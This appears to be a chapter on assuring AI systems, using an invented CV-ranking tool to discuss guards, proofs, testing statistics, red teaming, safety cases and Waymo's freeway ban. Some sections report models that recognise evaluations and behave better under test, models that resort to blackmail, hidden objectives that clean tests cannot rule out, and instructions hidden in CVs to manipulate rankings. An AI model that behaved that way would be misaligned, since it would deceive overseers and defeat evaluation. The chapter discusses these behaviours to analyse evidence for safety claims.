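The other part, Grok (unrelated to the later AI model of that name), located each kind of data. Developers had given the same data many different names, so Grok combined several clues. Patterns in column names covered nearly everything but were often wrong, while labels that developers had added by hand were reliable but rare. Grok then followed the data from file to program to file. If a program read IP addresses, the program and the files it wrote were also labeled "IP address", unless the program had shortened the addresses. An alarm went off when a label reached a program whose purpose the policy prohibited for that data.

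Five people built the system from scratch, and it covered tens of millions of lines of code written by several thousand developers. Grok took 20 minutes a day to update its inventory, and checking Bing's whole policy took another ten. The lawyers' clauses and the code could both change without a new round of meetings.

This worked partly because Bing's data programs were unusually simple. They shared no hidden memory, and the data had little influence on which instructions ran. Sen and colleagues expected that in an ordinary programming language such as Java, the labels would spread so widely that the alarms would become unmanageable. The check also relied on correct labels, so a marketing program that a developer had marked as "hiring" would pass.

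### When the data goes into a model's weights

The problem Sen and colleagues avoided applies fully to a trained model. Its weights (parameters) may all depend to some degree on every CV in the training data. A checker like Grok would have to label the whole model "CV", along with every program that uses it and everything those programs produce. The vendor could then use the model only for hiring. That restriction is safe and may even be right, but the checker could not distinguish a model that reproduces CVs from one that has learnt only that nurses need a licence.

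Shortening an IP address gave it a new label and a wider range of permitted uses. Training with differential privacy might also justify a new label for model weights, but somebody would have to decide which ε is low enough. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymous data that cover AI models. Brännvall and colleagues report that, under the draft, data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying each person in it is insignificant. The draft doesn't mention differential privacy.

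Deletion is also harder. An employer can erase a CV from a database and confirm that it has gone, but a model that learnt from it stays the same. Researchers call the removal of a record's influence from a model "unlearning". Exact methods retrain at least part of the model, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Approximate methods take less, but it is difficult to confirm that they worked. Even perfect removal can have side effects. In an experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the 10% of records that were easiest to detect and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe then became easy to detect, because they were now the unusual ones.

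If the vendor has given other companies the model's weights, it cannot get the weights back. If it had kept the model on its own computers and sold only answers, it could replace the model, but customers would still have the old answers. The employer therefore has good reason to insist on protection before training.

In the ranking system as first described, nobody trains on the CVs. The vendor sends each one to the AI developer's model as part of a request. A check in the style of Grok could show which CVs leave the vendor and for what purpose, but not whether the developer keeps the requests and trains on them. The contract, or a similar check on the developer's side, would have to cover that.

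### Guards around the model

For rules about behaviour rather than data, engineers can check the software that guards the model instead of proving that the model itself complies. For example, they can verify that this software withholds a shortlist until the recruiter has opened ten CVs that are not on it, without understanding how the model ranks CVs.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. The guard enforces nine rules with ordered exceptions. Under one rule, the robot waits a minute when a patient stops exercising, then shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are. If they have a physical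 problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one.

The guard runs alongside the robot's own software, checks each situation against the rules and intervenes when the robot would otherwise break one. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot. In simulation and on a real robot, the guard kept the robot within the rules with negligible delay.

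Each condition must be something the robot can evaluate, using a camera, a smartwatch or what the patient says. A patient who hides chest pain may get encouragement when they need a nurse, because the guard is applying its rules correctly to false information. The same limit applies to a guard on the ranking system, as these invented examples show.

| Rule | A guard can detect | It would miss |
|---|---|---|
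| Send no photographs to the model | An image in the file | A reference letter that describes the applicant's looks |
| Keep a CV while a challenge is open | An open case in the database | A complaint by telephone that nobody recorded |
| Use CVs only for hiring | A request from the marketing software | A recruiter who copies out an address by hand |
| Do not discriminate by sex | A first name in the text for the model | A low rank that results from a career break |

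The last row is the most serious, because no one can detect the breach from a single shortlist. A guard could block every shortlist with fewer than eight women, but that would be a quota, which may itself be unlawful. It could instead monitor the impact ratio over several months and stop the system when the ratio falls too low, but by then many women would have lost their chance of being shortlisted.

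Bloomfield and Rushby find the same difficulty in self-driving cars. A simple guard can calculate a safe braking distance, but only if it has the positions of the other vehicles, and finding those takes machine learning. They suggest layers of protection, in which a guard that uses AI is backed by a simpler one, down to a guard that engineers can fully check. They also recommend making the layers different from one another, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all.

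The benefit of using different models is easy to overestimate. As an invented example, suppose the ranking model breaks a rule in one case out of 100, and a second model that reviews its work misses one breach in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one breach gets through in every 10,000 cases. If the reviewer misses half of the first model's breaches because both learnt from similar text, one gets through in every 200 cases. Such correlated mistakes are realistic. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different companies.

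A guard also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an output. The robot can stop and call a nurse. If a guard withholds a shortlist and nobody has time to read the CVs, the employer may switch the guard off.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. It is difficult to apply to a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights, but often feasible for the ordinary software around the model.

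The first-name test is a good candidate for proof. Suppose the vendor's software deletes the applicant's first name wherever it occurs, and the model always gives the same score to the same text. Two CVs that differ only in the first name are then identical by the time the model scores them, so they must get the same score. An engineer can prove this from the vendor's code without knowing how the model works. The proof is stronger than any number of tests on pairs of CVs because it covers every name, including ones no tester would try.

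The proof holds only if its assumptions do. Language models often include some randomness, which the vendor would have to switch off. The software must also find the name wherever it appears, including in the email address and in sentences such as "Maria led a team of six". If engineers cannot show that it always does this, they have proved the property only for CVs in which the software finds every instance of the name.

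### Proving that everyone got the same rule

An applicant may suspect that the employer changed the ranking rule after seeing who had applied, or made an exception for the director's nephew. Publishing the rule would help to show whether this happened, but the vendor wants to keep it secret, and applicants who knew it could tailor their CVs to it.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law journal article by Kroll and six co-authors, proposes a way to prove procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The method relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, a string of characters that the organisation publishes, which reveals nothing about the rule but will not match any other rule later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

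For the ranking system, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Before the vacancy opens, the vendor publishes a commitment to its rule, which includes the version of the model, the instructions and the settings.
2. The software scores each CV and publishes a commitment to the CV and its score.
3. The vendor gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to their CV, produces their score.
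4. If there is a dispute, a court or regulator can order the vendor to open the envelope and show the rule itself.

If the software makes random choices, such as how to break a tie, the vendor also has to commit to the source of the randomness. Otherwise the vendor could repeat the draw until it got the result it wanted.

This would strengthen applicants' right to challenge a rejection, since they could confirm that nobody had treated their CV differently. But the vendor could commit to a rule that marks down career breaks, apply it to everyone and prove that it had done so. Kroll and his co-authors recognised that consistent treatment is only part of fairness, and that a fixed rule matters most because it gives an overseer something definite to examine. Producing such a proof for a large language model also takes far more computation than running the model, so a vendor might offer one only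 for the simple steps around the model or for disputed cases.

### Cheap proofs and the right statement

Cost used to be a main reason for avoiding formal proof, because specialists could spend years on a single program. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs at scale, which makes proving much cheaper. A small program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Tan observes that such a check works the same way whoever or whatever produced the work.

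Tan distinguishes the soundness of a checker from the faithfulness of the formal statement, which can be confused when a proof succeeds. A checker is sound if it accepts only what satisfies the formal statement, and the statement is faithful if it captures what the original requirement meant. Faithfulness is a matter of validation, so neither a sound checker nor a recorded approval of the statement can establish it.

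The first-name property doesn't fully capture the ban on discrimination, because a system that marks down career breaks can satisfy it for every possible CV. Requiring that the score not change with anything that correlates with sex would be too strict, because it could forbid the system to consider experience. No proof can show which requirement between these two the law sets, because the law isn't written in logic and courts are still interpreting it.

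Engineers can leave part of a requirement to people. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of an aircraft wing part. AI wrote a program that produced the part's shape and passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of a standard set in advance, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement. This was a single case, which Tan ran personally.

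The employer could do the same with its formal statement. Before anyone attempts a proof, employment lawyers could take past disputes in which they agree that a selection method was unlawful and check whether the statement rules out each method. If it allows any of them, it needs changing. When proofs are quick to produce, engineers can revise the statement in the morning and have a new proof by the afternoon, though the lawyers will still need time to read the revised statement.

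## Testing, and what a clean result is worth

The employer can prove only a few things about the ranking system, so it has to test the rest. If the vendor runs the first-name test on 3,000 pairs of CVs and every pair passes, the result is still compatible with ten breaches a year among the employer's 10,000 applications. It therefore doesn't prove that the system ignores first names.

### What a run of clean tests can show

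If a system breaks a rule in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, an examiner looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true breach rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n tests with no breaches would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 tests.

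| Clean tests | Highest breach rate they leave open | Breaches in 10,000 applications at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.01, or one in a century |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a system that has passed 3,000 tests could still produce 1,000 breaches in a million decisions.

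If a test fails and the vendor repairs the fault, the count of failure-free tests starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so only another long run without failure can restore confidence. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

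Testing the most critical software this way would take impractically long. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an examiner needs a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, just to conclude that the software has an even chance of running another billion without one. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

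A hiring system is much easier to test, because it makes few decisions and a computer can run them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for systems that receive inputs at different rates, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. It falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour and 16 days at one a month. The employer receives about one application an hour. To rule out a breach rate above one in a million, it would need 3 million clean tests. If each took one second (an invented figure), one machine could run them in about five weeks.

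A test also needs a way to decide whether each answer was right. For the first-name test, software can compare two ranks instantly. But to check whether the system rejected a suitable nurse, a person has to read the CV. At ten minutes per CV, 3 million CVs would take one recruiter about 280 years. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct.

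A vendor's good track record adds less assurance than buyers may expect. Suppose a vendor has built eight ranking systems, all successful, and the buyer knows nothing else about its methods. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 9/10. The formula assumes that the ninth system resembles the first eight, but they know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

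### Finding a gap between two groups

The rule of three suits rules that a single decision can break. Detecting a difference between two selection rates takes another calculation. Suppose the system shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, which puts the impact ratio exactly on the four-fifths line. The employer wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, and an 80% chance of noticing the gap when it is real. The number of people it needs in each group is:

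n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 850

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a gap half as wide, 30% against 27%, would take about 3,550 people in each group.

With 1,000 men and 800 women, the employer in the invented example has just enough applicants to detect the six-point gap. But it also needs to check each kind of job separately. If 500 men and 80 women apply for engineering posts, the same gap would be statistically significant only about one time in five, so the employer would learn very little from finding "no significant difference" there. It should report the range of gaps consistent with its figures, or combine several years of data if the system has not changed over that time.

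### Similar tests and unfamiliar CVs

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. A vendor could produce 3,000 test CVs by writing 30 templates and putting 100 names on each. If the system's mistakes depend mostly on the template, the vendor has in effect run 30 tests, and the upper limit on the breach rate rises from one in 1,000 to about one in ten.

The tests must also include each kind of input about as often as it occurs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. If the vendor tested the ranking on neat CVs from office workers, the result is weak evidence of how well it ranks scanned CVs from welders. The employer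 can reduce this problem by drawing its test CVs at random from last year's applications.

Random sampling has its own weakness, because it picks few rare cases. If one applicant in 2,000 holds a particular foreign qualification, a random sample of 3,000 will probably include only one or two of them. The employer could test a few hundred such CVs separately. It must then leave those results out of the overall breach rate, because it chose these CVs expecting problems.

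### Attackers do not choose at random

If a hidden phrase pushes any CV to the top of the list but occurs by chance in only one CV in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 CVs would miss it 97% of the time. The upper limit of one in 1,000 would be correct for ordinary applicants, but useless once someone posted the phrase online.

Security engineers look for such weaknesses through penetration testing. With the owner's permission, skilled testers try to break into a system under agreed rules on what they may attack and for how long. Their report describes each route they found, with evidence that it works. A tester might try to reach the vendor's CV database through its website, or with a password stolen from a recruiter. The test can also show whether anyone at the vendor notices the attack.

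AI red teaming applies the same idea but usually covers more than break-ins. Testers try to make a model produce harmful, biased or forbidden results, writing the inputs themselves or having another model generate thousands of them. For the ranking system, a red team could hide instructions in CVs, copy phrases from the job advertisement into them, or look for honest CVs that the system treats unfairly.

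With either method, an empty report shows only that these testers found nothing in the time and scope they had. When attempts do succeed, the effort a skilled team needs before its first success is a more useful figure than the proportion that succeed, especially if the same team repeats the exercise after a repair. If 40 of a red team's 1,000 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean 4% of applicants will manipulate the ranking, because the testers chose their attempts in order to succeed.

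Repairs are less final for a language model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often close a route of attack completely by correcting a faulty password check, but a hidden instruction that a vendor has blocked may still work when reworded or translated.

Critics have called some AI red teaming "security theatre", meaning that it is mainly for display. A company can choose the testers, give them a few days, keep their report private and then announce that experts have red-teamed its model. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A safety claim based on such red teaming would be fragile by this definition. They also argue that commercial haste, competition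 between countries and convenience favour evidence that is quick to produce, though they present this as a likely pattern and don't claim to have proved the cause.

This criticism is about how companies use red teaming, and the method can still be useful. If a red team finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, applicants are better off even if the vendor only wanted publicity. The employer can judge a test by asking what the testers were allowed to attack, how many hours they spent, what they found and what the vendor changed in response.

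### Systems that recognise a test

A test can match real use in every respect the examiner thought of and still mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean results, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

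Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced language models can often tell an evaluation from real use, and that some behave better when they believe they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from deployment, and in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their situation. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, because test scenarios tend to be tidier and more artificial than real work.

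The rule of three fails if the system complies whenever it recognises a test, because 3,000 or 3 million clean tests then show only how it behaves under test. As with the road measurements, the vendor could test the system in live use. It could take real CVs, change only the first name and send them to the model among the ordinary applications, then remove them before the recruiter sees the shortlist. It could also compare the women's selection rate in its tests with the rate in live use. A large difference would need an explanation, though the cause could be harmless, such as a different mix of vacancies.

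### Why clean tests cannot rule out a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests are enough to set limits on bias or to show that a model has a certain capability, but not to show that it doesn't deceive or has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. A model that conceals a goal during testing produces the same test results as one that never had the goal.

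Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the argument exact:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean tests | hidden objective) / P(clean tests | no hidden objective)

If a model with a hidden objective always conceals it, the probability of a clean test is 1 whether or not the objective exists, so a clean result doesn't change the odds. An examiner who initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 5% should still put it at 5% after a million clean tests.

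The conclusion depends on perfect concealment. Suppose instead that concealment fails in one test out of 1,000. The model then has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and if it does, the examiner's suspicion should fall from 5% to about 0.3%. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out clumsy but not skilful concealment, and nobody can measure how often concealment fails if successful deceptions look like honest answers. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

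Similarly, it is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Giving usable instructions for a weapon even once shows that a model has that capability, but if it fails to do so in a thousand tests, the reason may only be that the testers wrote poor prompts.

Their more favourable verdict on bias tests also depends on the model not recognising the test, since a model that does could behave well during it. This risk is smaller for the first-name test, because an examiner can run it on real CVs, and a model doing a recruiter's ordinary work has few clues that a particular CV is part of a test.

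Some people reply that aviation and medicine already manage with behavioural tests and a careful argument built on them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what they can do. But aviation has had the same dispute. Littlewood and Strigini recall complaining that its software standard, in their paraphrase, required a very low failure probability, stated that nobody could prove it, and then allowed some other, insufficient method. Aircraft software has nevertheless had an excellent record. As Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge, a claim can be true even when the evidence for it is too weak.

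Another reply is to limit what the model can do, rather than try to find out whether it has a hidden objective. With suitable guards, the risk may be acceptable either way. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this answers a different question, because it depends on the guards working. That question may be the more practical one for the employer, since a ranking model that can only return a list of names has few ways to act on a hidden objective.

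### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small program trained to use those numbers to recognise a property such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

At those rates, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive (an invented figure). Among 100,000 answers, the probe would correctly flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. An examiner could still use the probe to decide which answers to investigate, but not to prove that a model was deceptive.

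Seth and Sankarapu also describe a game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data, but that comparison does not separate the benefit of the tools from the benefit of the data. In another experiment they cite, a probe showed that a model's inclination to refuse a request dropped sharply while it was still reasoning, which a tester who saw only the answer could not have detected.

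A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. For example, a probe might find that the ranking model still represents an applicant's sex after the vendor has removed the names. This would show that the information is available to the model, but not that it affects the ranking. A researcher could test for an effect with activation patching, which means altering or switching off that part of the model's activity and seeing whether the ranks change. The vendor rents the model, so it would have to ask the AI developer to do this.

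Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that combines three kinds of evidence, because any single technique can mislead. Their example is a developer's claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons.

1. A probe must predict from internal activity whether a request calls for a refusal. Its score must be at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
2. Switching off the parts of the model that the developer identifies must clearly reduce refusals.
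3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside checker would repeat all this in a sealed computing environment, without seeing the model's weights, and publish the result whatever it was. Seth and Sankarapu consider the probes and smaller patching experiments feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching in such an environment is not yet feasible for the largest models.

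The trial accepts only claims that the checker can test on a set of examples, such as "The model refuses these requests", so it would not settle the question that motivates it. The claim "The model has no hidden objective" would qualify only if somebody could supply examples of the objective, and an examiner who had those would already know what to look for. The proposal can therefore strengthen claims about known behaviour, and could give researchers practice for the harder case of hidden objectives.

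Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at the AI company Google DeepMind from trying to explain completely how models work inside to using more limited, practical methods. They name its rival Anthropic as an exception. Studies they cite support the shift by showing that sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activity into separate meaningful features, did worse than simpler linear probes on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that claims about hidden objectives need evidence from inside the model, but that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle such claims on their own.

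Internal evidence is therefore useful for finding problems but much weaker as proof that there are none. A developer that finds signs of deception inside a model has good reason to delay its release, but its tools may also miss signs that are there.

### Fewer crashes, but a closed construction zone

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an unusually large amount of evidence from real use. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

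An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). At 1.28 per million miles, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes in the whole study, so the city figures are based on few crashes. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that an average holds everywhere.

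On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

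Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. It changed its cars and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The department said, in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the "recurring incursions" had continued after those corrective actions and posed an imminent hazard where construction workers were present. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, but its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

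The crash figures and the ban are compatible because they concern different requirements. A crash rate averages over every mile, and so few of those miles are in closed work zones that a car could enter every closure it came to and barely change the average. Passengers in California had also been able to take freeway trips only since November 2025, with a break of about two months.

Waymo stressed that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but three harmless entries are weak evidence of safety, and the department did not have to wait for a fourth before acting. For three clean trials, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on the chance of injury per entry. The record is therefore compatible with a better than even chance that the next entry injures somebody. The evidence is weaker still because cars that entered the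 same closure are hardly independent trials.

A lower crash rate mostly benefits passengers and other road users, while a work crew behind the barriers depends on every driver obeying the road closure. Crashes alone therefore don't cover everyone at risk, though there is a serious case for judging the cars by them. If the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a ban could send passengers back to more dangerous cars, and human drivers also ignore closures. But the ban did not apply to city streets, where Waymo's record is strongest.

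The miles behind the crash rate were also driven using software that has since changed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua this was a reason to be cautious about the figures. A change may also fail to fix the fault it was meant to correct. Waymo made changes after May, believed it had corrected the fault and resumed the rides, but its cars entered a closure again.

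A direct count of broken rules would fill part of the gap. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that new state regulations let police cite driverless cars for moving violations. In the report, self-driving safety expert Phil Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is how people use the information. Citations record violations even when no one is hurt, but only the violations an officer sees.

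The employer could make the same mistake with its hiring figures. Suppose new staff have stayed longer and applicants have complained less since it introduced the ranking system. Those are good outcomes, but the system could still be marking women down for career breaks. The employer has to test for discrimination to find out whether the system complies with the ban on it.

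## Putting the evidence into an argument that can be challenged

The employer now has a proof about first names, 3,000 test results, a list of hazards and a monthly chart of shortlisting rates. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the ranking system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that outsiders can look for weak steps. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

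A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that can support a claim, such as a test result or a record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are the parts of that reasoning accepted without support. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

### A small case for the ranking system

In this invented case, the employer claims that the ranking system will be acceptably fair to the women and men who apply next year, and divides that claim into five sub-claims.

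| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements capture what "fair" means here | Employment lawyers tried them on past disputes | Those disputes resemble this employer's hiring |
| First names do not affect the ranks | A proof about the vendor's code and 3,000 clean tests | Nobody has changed the software or the model |
| Women and men reach the shortlist at similar rates for each kind of job | Last year's impact ratios | Enough people applied for each kind of job |
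| The ranks reflect ability equally well for both sexes | A practical test of randomly chosen applicants, marked without names | The test measures what the jobs need |
| People find and correct the remaining errors | Records of challenges, and of CVs that recruiters opened from outside the shortlist | Rejected applicants know that they can complain |

The argument is that the system is acceptably fair if its requirements are right, it meets them, and people correct the failures that remain. A critic could raise three defeaters against it.

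1. Career breaks. The critic submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, and the CV with the gap ranks 12 places lower on average. This puts women at a disadvantage, so it is a reason to think the main claim is false. The vendor has to change the system and test it again.
2. A new model. The AI developer replaced the language model after the tests. The new model may be just as fair, but the old results no longer show it. The vendor can repeat the tests.
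3. Too few engineers. Only 80 women applied for engineering posts, so the figures could hide a large gap. The employer can't produce more applicants. It can drop engineering posts from the claim, or accept the doubt and record who accepted it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The career-break result is a rebutting defeater, and the other two are undercutting. New evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting defeater, but if a rebutting defeater is sound, the system or the claim has to change.

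### How doubt adds up

Suppose the employer is 95% sure of each sub-claim and the doubts are independent. The main claim needs all five, so the employer's confidence in the whole case is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the whole case would be only 36%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, the employer would have to be about 99% sure of each of its five sub-claims. If the doubts are related, overall confidence with five sub-claims at 95% each could be anywhere from 75%, if no two would ever fail together, to 95%, if they would all fail together.

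The 95% figure is a judgement, and the calculation leaves out doubt about whether the five sub-claims are enough. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking such arguments by computer, also rejects the idea that a single measurement can express confidence. The calculation is most useful for showing that a long argument can be weak even when every step looks strong.

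### A case written to persuade

People usually write an assurance case to get a system approved. This gives them a reason to collect supporting evidence and overlook doubts, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as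 complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

Leveson's general objection, in the 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, was that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. The Nimrod inquiry also found incompetence and organisational failings, so we can't tell from the accident how much the form of the safety case was to blame.

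### Making room for doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby also regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Their method, first set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps the assurance case but makes its rules stricter. Authors may build an argument from only five kinds of step (the hiring examples are invented):

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "fair" becomes a list of requirements.
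- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of job.
- Substitution replaces a claim with another that supports it, such as one about last year's applicants for one about next year's.
- Calculation derives a figure, such as an impact ratio, from other figures.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or a record.

Each step should generally be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its sub-claims are. The conditions that make a step deductive become claims too. For example, if the employer splits its claim by kind of job, it also has to show that its list of jobs is complete.

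Authors must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. The vendor measured ranks for 3,000 pairs of CVs, but wants to conclude that the system treats women fairly. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much the evidence raises an examiner's confidence in a claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. As an invented example, suppose a fair system would pass the first-name test 95% of the time, and a system that marks down career breaks would pass it 90% of the time. An examiner who was 50% sure that the system was fair should be only 51% sure after a pass.

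The finished argument must be indefeasible, meaning that the people who wrote it cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. They must refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the defeaters in the file so that a later examiner can see which doubts they considered. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts found in publicly available safety cases into types. Examiners could use it as a starting list, although it has not yet been tested with users.

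Authors or reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not acceptable. This comes close to what Leveson asked for, especially when someone other than the original authors writes it.

Somebody has to refuse approval while serious doubts remain. The Nimrod's open hazards show that recording doubts is not enough. Refusing is easier if the organisation set a rule before it saw the results. The employer could decide in January that no shortlist will go out while a rebutting defeater is unanswered or the impact ratio for office posts is below 0.80. Assurance 2.0 does not supply such thresholds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have to propose their own.

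### One developer's argument and its reviewers

Safety cases for the most advanced AI models attracted wide interest from 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, researched them and published sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

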